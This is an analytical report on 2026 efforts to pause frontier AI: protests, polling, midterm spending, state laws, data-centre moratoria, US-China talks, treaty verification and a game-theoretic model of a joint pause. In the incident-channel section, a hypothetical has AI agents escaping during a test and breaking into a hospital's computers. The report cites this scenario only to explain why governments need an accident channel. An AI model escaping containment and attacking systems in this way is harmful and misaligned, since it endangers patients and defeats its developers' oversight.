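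Campaigners have to rely on history to argue that persuading politicians can lead to negotiations. Irreplaceable's appeal for the walkout, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, says that a million people filled Central Park in 1982 and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". But the INF Treaty came more than five years later, under a different Soviet leader. The European protests are a better precedent because they helped produce the American offer of 1981, but they were far larger than any march about AI.

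PauseAI supports the last link, in which other countries join, by citing the bans on blinding lasers and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Armies had little need for blinding lasers. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Governments could copy the trade restrictions by refusing to sell chips to countries outside an AI treaty. They would find it harder to offer a substitute for the most capable model, because much of its value to a state comes from being better than rivals' models.

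### What the polls measured

Three surveys from September 2026 asked Americans about the pace of AI, each with different wording. The AP-NORC survey interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September and asked whether AI in the United States was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly".

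Reuters and Ipsos asked a more direct question in an online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Slowing AI development would be a good thing according to 55% of respondents and a bad thing according to 13% (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). About a third were unsure or did not answer, even though 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

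In a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, respondents wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The campaigns usually demand something in between, a pause in training larger models that leaves existing ones in use. None of the three surveys described such a pause, so support for it could be well below support for slowing down.

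Support also depends on how a question mentions China. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people which mattered more, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. In an earlier poll for the AI Policy Institute, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first (TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*).

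Both questions require respondents to choose one goal over the other. The CBS survey did not, and most respondents wanted both a slower pace and for the United States to develop AI faster than China. They can have both only if China also slows down or the American lead is large enough for the United States to give up part of it. None of these questions included the condition that China would continue while the United States paused, so the 73% who put safety first cannot be counted as supporting a unilateral pause.

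Other answers suggest that competing with China matters less to people than politicians assume. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). Republicans cared more about that competition than Democrats did.

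It is unclear how much any of this affects votes. In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, but they may still vote on prices or health care. Reagan won easily in 1984 even though the nuclear freeze was popular. Voters who care most about AI also have no obvious party to vote for. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

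### Extinction, jobs, art and schools

People come to these protests for different reasons. At the London march in November, a 33-year-old called Chris feared that a superintelligent system might destroy humanity while pursuing power. At a protest in February, a picture-book illustrator called AI "the thief of everything" on a flag that had taken six hours to make. Others there talked about the water and electricity that data centres use.

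Hunter Glenn, who protested in San Francisco in July, had lost his job as a copywriter soon after his employer adopted AI tools. But he told the Los Angeles Times that he was more worried about AI's threat to civilization (*They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs*, 2026). In October, students at Florida A&M University walked out over AI surveillance, and Boston's protesters included the Massachusetts Teachers Association, whose president asked for "educators, not ed-tech" (Boston 25 News, 2026).

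The breadth helps with a weakness that the protest research group Social Change Lab identified in 2025. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, it argued that AI's dangers felt too abstract or distant to make many people angry. A copywriter who lost his job to AI can describe a harm he has suffered, which no one can do for extinction. Unions and environmental groups also bring members and money. Irreplaceable listed 18 partners for the walkout, including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, and Stop the AI Race.

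A wider coalition also makes more demands. On its home page, Irreplaceable promises "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and only the slowdown concerns the systems that might escape human control. A government could compensate workers, protect artists' copyright and limit data centres without delaying any frontier model. Many marchers would then have good reason to stop protesting. The movement against nuclear testing lost supporters in a similar way after the partial test ban of 1963.

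Narrow demands can be much easier to win, as campaigns over AI in schools show. A coalition of New York parents wanted a two-year pause on generative AI in the city's public schools. The city adopted a one-year moratorium for many younger pupils, and on 3 November Google announced that its AI tools would be off in school systems unless administrators turned them on. Parents rallied in seven cities the following week, arguing that this was not enough (Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026)). A school district can stop using AI without waiting for rivals to do so, because its pupils are not put at a competitive disadvantage if children in another city keep using it. The parents' progress therefore gives little reason to expect a pause in frontier training.

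Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, thinks the variety is itself an argument for a pause, because people with different fears have "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". They agree at least on that slogan. But Irreplaceable's partners are mostly progressive groups, while the superintelligence statement had attracted conservatives too. If Republican voters start to see the pause as a Democratic cause, the campaigns could lose some of the 54% who now agree with them about the pace of AI.

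### Does alarm feed the race?

Campaigners who stress how powerful AI could become may make governments and companies want it more. The clearest case is the founding of OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned about extinction from AI longer and more insistently than almost anyone, and in 2023 Altman credited him with having done more than anyone else to accelerate the field.

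Whether the same thing happens to governments depends on how they interpret the warning. They may conclude that AI is a prize worth winning, or that the winner would not control it. Only the second conclusion lowers the payoff for racing alone in the two-player example. Marchers in San Francisco in July carried signs that fit each conclusion. "AI is a weapon of mass destruction" fits the first, because states have spent fortunes to acquire such weapons. "In a race off a cliff no one wins" fits the second.

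Protesters in 2026 probably add little to what governments already believe about AI's power, because the companies advertise it constantly and with far more money. Trump, who opposes a slowdown because he says it would give China an advantage, already considered AI valuable without hearing it from protesters. The objection was stronger in 2015, when few powerful people took advanced AI seriously and convincing one investor could add a competitor, but it is still a good reason to choose the second sign.

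### When protest puts people off

Pull the Plug interrupts industry events, a tactic other AI campaigns have rejected. It has about 300 members, and its organisers say an anonymous donor in the AI industry funds it. In autumn 2026 three activists entered a London hotel where an Nvidia executive was speaking at a dinner, unfurled a banner and filmed staff removing them. An earlier interruption at an AI conference received 153,000 likes on Instagram and coverage in the *Washington Post*.

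Attention of this kind can reduce support. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about or watched protests for several causes. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or damaged property, and in five of the six experiments they also became less favourable to the cause. They found it harder to identify with the protesters, whatever they had thought of the issue beforehand. Shouting at a dinner is much milder than blocking a motorway, so Pull the Plug may lose little support.

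Disruption by one group can even help another. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that people who read about a faction using radical tactics became more supportive of a moderate faction in the same movement. The moderate faction looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands did not have this effect. PauseAI might gain in the same way from Pull the Plug's interruptions, but only if the public can tell the two groups apart, which may be hard because they organised February's London march together.

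## Elections, AI laws and local opposition to data centres

Legislatures, governors and town councils can order a company to stop, while protesters can only ask it to. In the United States, public concern about AI reached all of these bodies in 2026. Candidates who had attacked the technology industry won seats in Congress, states passed laws on frontier models, and towns refused to host data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. So far, only the local refusals and a few state moratoria have stopped anyone from building anything, and their supporters were mostly worried about electricity bills and water.

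### Money in the midterms

Two networks of political committees spent about $117 million between them on the elections of 3 November 2026. Both used super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and supports light federal regulation in place of state laws. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), Leading the Future copied a committee that the cryptocurrency industry had set up to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties.

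Public First supports candidates who want stricter rules. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded it. Public First Action, part of the same network, raised $80 million. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that half of it came from Anthropic. AI companies and their investors therefore paid for much of both networks' campaigns, and neither network wanted AI development to stop.

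Their best-known contest was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI. In his Democratic primary for Congress that June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Bores lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much, so the industry's money can't fully explain his defeat. But other legislators could see that sponsoring an AI law might lead a well-funded group to spend against them.

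Leading the Future also lost some of its own support because of the victory. After strong objections from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. By then both networks had mostly withdrawn from direct campaigning. According to HR NEWS's summary of an analysis by The Intercept, they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

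Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit counted. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher success rate is poor evidence of influence, because it had backed plenty of candidates in safe seats. It also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but disagreed with the group by coming out in favour of state AI regulation. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written two of the most far-reaching state AI laws.

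### Did AI decide the elections?

Some candidates who attacked the industry won their races. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on data centres and defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). In South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points, the Republican Darline Graham lost a Senate race despite $4.8 million in support from committees linked to Leading the Future.

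In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. This is the most direct evidence that the issue influenced votes, but the pollsters named the issue instead of letting voters raise it, and a voter who wanted more data centres could have given the same answer. In polls taken before the election, voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes.

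Democrats were also gaining across the country, for many reasons, so gains by candidates who attacked data centres may partly reflect that national trend. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) treats the results as a warning to politicians allied with the AI industry, but also describes strong national headwinds against Republicans.

Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union counted at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had backed a federal moratorium on data centres, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. The count doesn't show how much backing the moratorium affected their share of the vote. Measuring that would require comparing them with Democrats in similar districts who ignored the subject. In September, Data Center Watch's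 *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found "limited evidence" that a candidate's position on data centres consistently determined who won.

Politicians may change their behaviour even if the issue moved few votes in November. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money, and that fear would give them a reason to support regulation.

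A new federal law would still be hard to pass. It would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of Trump, who opposes slowing AI down. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed to the 60-vote requirement after the election. The industry can therefore lose many races and still block a bill with the support of 41 senators or the president.

### What the new laws require

States have passed AI laws while Congress has been deadlocked. California's SB 53, which Wiener wrote and Anthropic endorsed, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar plans and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 and the AI laws that California adopted in September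 2026 also rely on audits and disclosure.

None of these laws limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may train the next one. New York came closest with the version of the RAISE Act that legislators first passed in June 2025, which would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition but kept the duties to publish and report.

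Incident reports and audits could still provide some of the verification that a conditional commitment needs, and a company cannot withdraw from a legal duty as it can from a voluntary promise. But checking whether a company has followed its own safety plan tells an auditor little about how fast the company is training its next model, unless the plan covers that too.

Even these modest laws met resistance in Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the industry still wants Congress to create one national system that would override the states. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* describes this as a key dispute between the rival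 committees. The Senate's 60-vote rule protects the state laws by making them as hard to override as a strict federal law is to pass.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is roughly the power that New York gave up. But withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop an American company from training its successor in the United States.

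The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to set up internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It came five weeks before the midterms and gave the administration something to offer worried voters without a new law. There is no direct evidence, however, that the election determined its timing.

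### Towns against data centres

Opponents of a data centre usually object to its effects on nearby residents. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, an early survey of the opposition, lists the most common complaints as higher utility bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. The complaint about bills is about who pays when a utility has to build new power lines and substations for one very large customer. Fortune (2026) quotes a resident who told local media, "It doesn't go to the developer." In Memphis, Black-led groups campaigned against pollution from Elon Musk's xAI data centre, and Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national opposition to that dispute.

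These objections helped unite people who disagree about almost everything else, and they gave each town a specific building to oppose. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a proposal to require public hearings on large industrial projects. Other trackers give slightly different totals because they define the measures differently. About 266,000 people voted on the measures, and 77% supported restrictions. Ohio had about 20 of the measures.

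Some of these campaigns were very small. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, organisers first heard that they needed 155 valid signatures to put a limit on the ballot. They submitted 301, of which officials accepted 192, but then learned that the city charter required 212. They collected more in the last hours before the deadline and finished with 229. Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* also describes how Sunbury, a city of under 9,000 people, voted against data centres larger than 25 megawatts, blocking a $2 billion project that Amazon had planned to start in 2028.

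Many of the local measures against data centres apply only above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited period such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. Capital B therefore overstated the result when it reported that voters everywhere except Harwood had banned construction or halted all planned facilities. A developer that pays for its own power lines or generates its own electricity may meet the main objection without building any less.

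State governments have begun to act as well. On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on new data centres (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026). The state stopped issuing environmental permits for those of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while it wrote rules. Developers there had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to the grid, according to Linklaters (2026). Earlier, a statewide ban in Maine fell one vote short in the state's House.

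### The Texas pause

Texas is the best test of whether electoral pressure can make a government restrain the industry, because its governor, Greg Abbott, had been one of its strongest supporters. He signed a law in 2015 that gave large data centres long tax breaks, and in November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". By the summer of 2026, when he was running for re-election and rural communities were objecting to new projects, he wanted to end the tax breaks.

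On 3 August Governor Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection through ERCOT, which runs the grid that serves most of the state. No project could move forward until the audit was complete. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), requests for connection had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90% of the requested capacity was for data centres. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

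Hinojosa said that Abbott would probably lift the moratorium on 4 November, the day after the election. His office notified the agency on 13 November, nine days later than she predicted, and permits resumed by 16 November, as Mesa (2026) recounts in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. The official reason was that ERCOT had finished gathering information about the effects on communities, but ERCOT's reports were not due until 10 December. The first permit after the freeze appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to Kern (2026) in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*.

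The order of events suggests that Abbott acted partly to avoid losing votes. He restricted the industry before the election and relaxed the restriction soon after it. The grid problem was real, so he might have ordered some kind of audit anyway, but the problem still existed in November.

The pause also had gaps from the start. About 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's region, and a data centre that generates its own electricity does not need a grid connection, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The September order partly closed these gaps by covering environmental permits. But a report by two campaign groups said that within days the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres. Abbott's press secretary replied that no permits had been approved.

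Hinojosa has promised her own moratorium when she takes office on 19 January 2027, to last until legislators pass new protections. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) reports that she can probably impose it alone. She will need approval from the state Senate, which Republicans still control, to end the tax breaks and give communities more say.

### Delays compared with construction

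Data Center Watch publishes the most widely quoted count of the opposition's effect. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. In the next three months the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

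Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security company, and sells research on political risk to clients who may want to build or invest in data centres, so it has a commercial reason to find that the risk is large. It publishes its totals but charges for the project-level data, so outsiders cannot easily check why it blames opposition for a particular delay. Its headline figure also combines cancelled projects with delayed ones. In its first report, which covered about two years, it counted $18 billion of projects blocked by opponents and another $46 billion delayed, so delays made up most of the total.

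Many of these projects might have been late in any case. Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the American capacity due in 2026 would be delayed or cancelled, mainly because developers could not get enough power or electrical equipment (Sims, 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*). Construction Dive (2026) reports waits of 40 to more than 60 weeks for some of that equipment. A 180-day moratorium may not delay a project any further if its developer already has to wait a year for transformers.

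| | Value | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| US projects blocked or delayed, January–June 2026 | $198 billion | Data Center Watch |
| US data-centre construction spending, January–June 2026 | $81.5 billion | Guckes and Bell |
| Projects under way in the Americas, mid-2026 | $445 billion | GlobalData |
| Whole pipeline in the Americas, mid-2026 | $1.6 trillion | GlobalData |

The first figure is the announced value of whole projects, some of which might never have gone ahead, while the second is what developers spent in six months. The $198 billion is about 12% of the pipeline in GlobalData's *Project Insight* (2026), which includes other countries in the Americas and many projects still at an early stage. The trend in spending is more informative. Guckes and Bell (2026) found in *Data Center Report* that spending in the first half of 2026 had already exceeded the $72.5 billion spent in all of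 2025. Opposition and construction both reached record levels in the same months, so opposition did not stop the boom, though it may have slowed its growth.

The Texas figures need the same caution. BloombergNEF, a research firm, estimated that the August audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centre load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). But only 5.99 gigawatts of data centre capacity were under construction in the whole United States at the end of 2025, according to figures from the property firm CBRE in Business Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?*. Most of the capacity that could be delayed therefore existed only as requests. In June, the chair of the state's utility commission had said that much of it would never arrive.

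Construction already under way continued. Oracle is building a campus for OpenAI at Abilene as part of the Stargate project. Six of its eight buildings, with an estimated 618 megawatts of capacity, were complete by September, and the research group Epoch AI thinks the last two came online around 1 November. Frontier developers can thus keep adding computing power for some time after a moratorium begins. The moratorium would affect their models, if at all, only once they run out of approved sites.

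Some projects move elsewhere when they meet local opposition. In June the city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, but Superior has no power over what Hermantown allows. On a larger scale, CBRE's figures show that development shifted towards Louisiana and Texas, where land was easier to find, as opposition and power shortages grew in northern Virginia. Developers can also keep the site and change the design, by building below a size limit or generating power on site. Gas-fired generation reduces demand on the grid but causes the kind of air pollution that residents of Memphis were fighting.

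Projects may also be moving abroad. North America's share of the power in new proposals for giant data centres fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026). Local opposition may have contributed, but so may power shortages and foreign governments' plans for AI. Nobody has yet traced many projects from an American town that refused them to a foreign one that accepted them.

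Local refusals of data centres would matter more if good sites ran short. A developer that needs a gigawatt has few places to choose from, so a refusal from a town with spare power is a bigger setback than one from a town without. However, the National Law Review's article on the ballot measures notes that data centres which already have approval and power will face less new competition and may charge higher rents. Limits on new sites could therefore protect the companies that already control the most computing power.

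A federal moratorium would stop developers from moving between states, though not from moving overseas. At least 47 winning candidates supported one, and they would hold about a tenth of the seats in Congress.

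## An AI agreement between the United States and China

Neither Congress nor the Chinese government can impose a moratorium on the other country's developers, so only an agreement between the two governments could restrain developers in both. By the end of November 2026, the governments had agreed to discuss AI's risks and to warn each other of accidents, but they had not agreed to limit what anyone may develop.

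### The September deal and the November meetings

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. They took the subject up again in September 2026 during trade negotiations led by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the same round covered tariff cuts. The AI talks therefore depend on trade relations, and a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt them.

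President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week, and each government published its own account of the meeting. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. Both governments announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese government called it an AI dialogue and said the exchange would take place in November.

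The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the new name, but the name does not appear in the Chinese text. The American wording could mislead readers, because the two governments had not singled out superintelligence, in the usual sense of the word, for discussion.

Trump and Xi described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and said China's position was the same. Xi called for AI development to stay under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

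Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, without mentioning weapons.

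Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would require human control over many more operations, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that nobody has explained whether a commander must approve each strike or only the overall operation. Even a precise rule would restrict how armies use AI but leave companies free to build more capable models.

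The promised session of the dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade talks. It is unclear whether the session took place, and neither government is known to have announced a result. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

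### What an incident channel can do

If an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack. A channel between the governments would let Washington explain what had happened and help stop the intrusion. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would now assure the other that such an incident was not deliberate.

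The two governments have not said what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Officials would then need to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. US state laws such as California's SB 53 already require some of these reports, so domestic campaigns for disclosure could help secure some of the reports the channel would depend on.

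The United States and China could report every AI accident to each other and still keep racing, because a warning channel doesn't limit development. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, and by 1986 the Soviet nuclear stockpile was about nine times larger. Shared reports might gradually convince both governments that nobody could safely win the race, which would make a joint halt more attractive. But a channel that makes accidents easier to manage could also make racing seem less dangerous.

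Few specialists expect the dialogue to produce limits soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

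### What inspectors would have to check

A pause needs a definition that inspectors can apply. Most proposals measure computing power, because frontier training requires many thousands of specialised chips. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, published a proposal called Plan A in 2026. Under this plan, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the plan's terms: each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only at audited sites.

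Inspectors would begin by comparing the number of chips that factories had made with the number held in data centres. If 50,000 chips were missing, a hidden project might have them. Few companies can make advanced chips, so new production would be fairly easy to follow. Chips already sold would be harder to trace, and American prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling restricted ones to China.

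Large data centres are easier to find because they draw as much electricity as a city and give off heat that satellites can detect. But finding one doesn't reveal whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, since the same chips can do both. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that chips could occasionally save a record of the model they were working on. The developer would keep a log of its training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of that training to check the log against the chips' records. This could expose an unreported training run, but only if it used chips that had been counted.

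Better algorithms pose a different problem because they let developers do the same work with fewer chips. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computing power needed to reach a given performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, work that needs 1,000 chips at the start of a five-year pause would need about six at the end. Progress might slow during a pause, since researchers test many ideas in large experiments, but a fixed limit on computing power would still become looser every year.

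In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations (about a twentieth of the estimated figure for GPT-4), put groups of more than 16 top-end chips under supervision, and restrict research into better algorithms. The research restriction would be the hardest to check, because a few people can develop an algorithm on ordinary computers and a government could order them to keep it secret.

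In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker is nevertheless fairly hopeful about agreements that cover large numbers of chips. Baker reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with an AI treaty would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have managed. Governments would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing commercial or military secrets. Baker also advises them to start with an incomplete system they can strengthen quickly when political will appears.

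The history of nuclear inspection supports that advice. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared and missed a weapons programme elsewhere. In 1997 governments adopted stronger rules that gave inspectors wider access in countries that accepted them. Those governments could build on an existing inspection agency, but there is no such agency for AI.

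*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still expose a violation. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of this equipment, so if the two governments agreed to a pause now, they could not immediately start checking compliance.

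### How long a joint pause could last

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled how long two rivals would choose to maintain a pause when either could cheat. In his example, the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's work, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the leader halts alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

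A simpler version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, shows where the doubling comes from. Let *u* be the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Catching up then takes (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u* times the original lag. If diffusion supplies four fifths of the follower's progress, *u* is 4 and the result is about 2. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion it would require, but did not measure that share.

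Suppose both countries pause work on more capable models but continue safety research. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, and a country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so the pause needs monitoring.

If inspectors catch a country cheating in time, the other country restarts and both return to a race worth 1. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 minus 2.2 times the chance of detection. At a 32% chance of detection, it is worth 2.5, the same as complying. Above that, complying is worth more, so inspections can deter cheating even if they would miss some of it.

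Each country would accept this monitoring if it lowered its payoff by no more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from a joint pause and a race. At the start, inspectors have 12 months to achieve a 32% chance of detection. The monitoring this requires lowers each country's payoff by about 0.86, so both would accept it.

The calculation changes because both countries keep installing chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but a country that cheats later has more chips to close it with. Catching up would take 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors must therefore work faster, which costs more. The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when catching up would take 6.9 months. After that, both governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

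| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting after an alarm takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

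If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would effectively last its full planned term of 36 months. After month 31.8, a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, deterring cheating would cost 1.72 at the start, more than either country would pay, so they would never enter the agreement.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. He assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself, and he sets the time available to catch a cheating leader at 12 months. He counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. The risk of exposing those secrets could prevent an agreement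 that looks affordable in the example.

Deterrence in the model is also weaker than many governments would want. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. Mutual racing remains a stable outcome, as in the assurance game.

A pause in training gets harder to protect as chips accumulate. If both countries also stopped adding chips, the time needed to catch up would shrink much more slowly, or not at all, though better algorithms could still shorten it. The American campaigns against data centres, though concerned with electricity bills, are therefore pushing for something close to what a treaty would need, but a treaty would also need matching limits in China.

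### The Biological Weapons Convention

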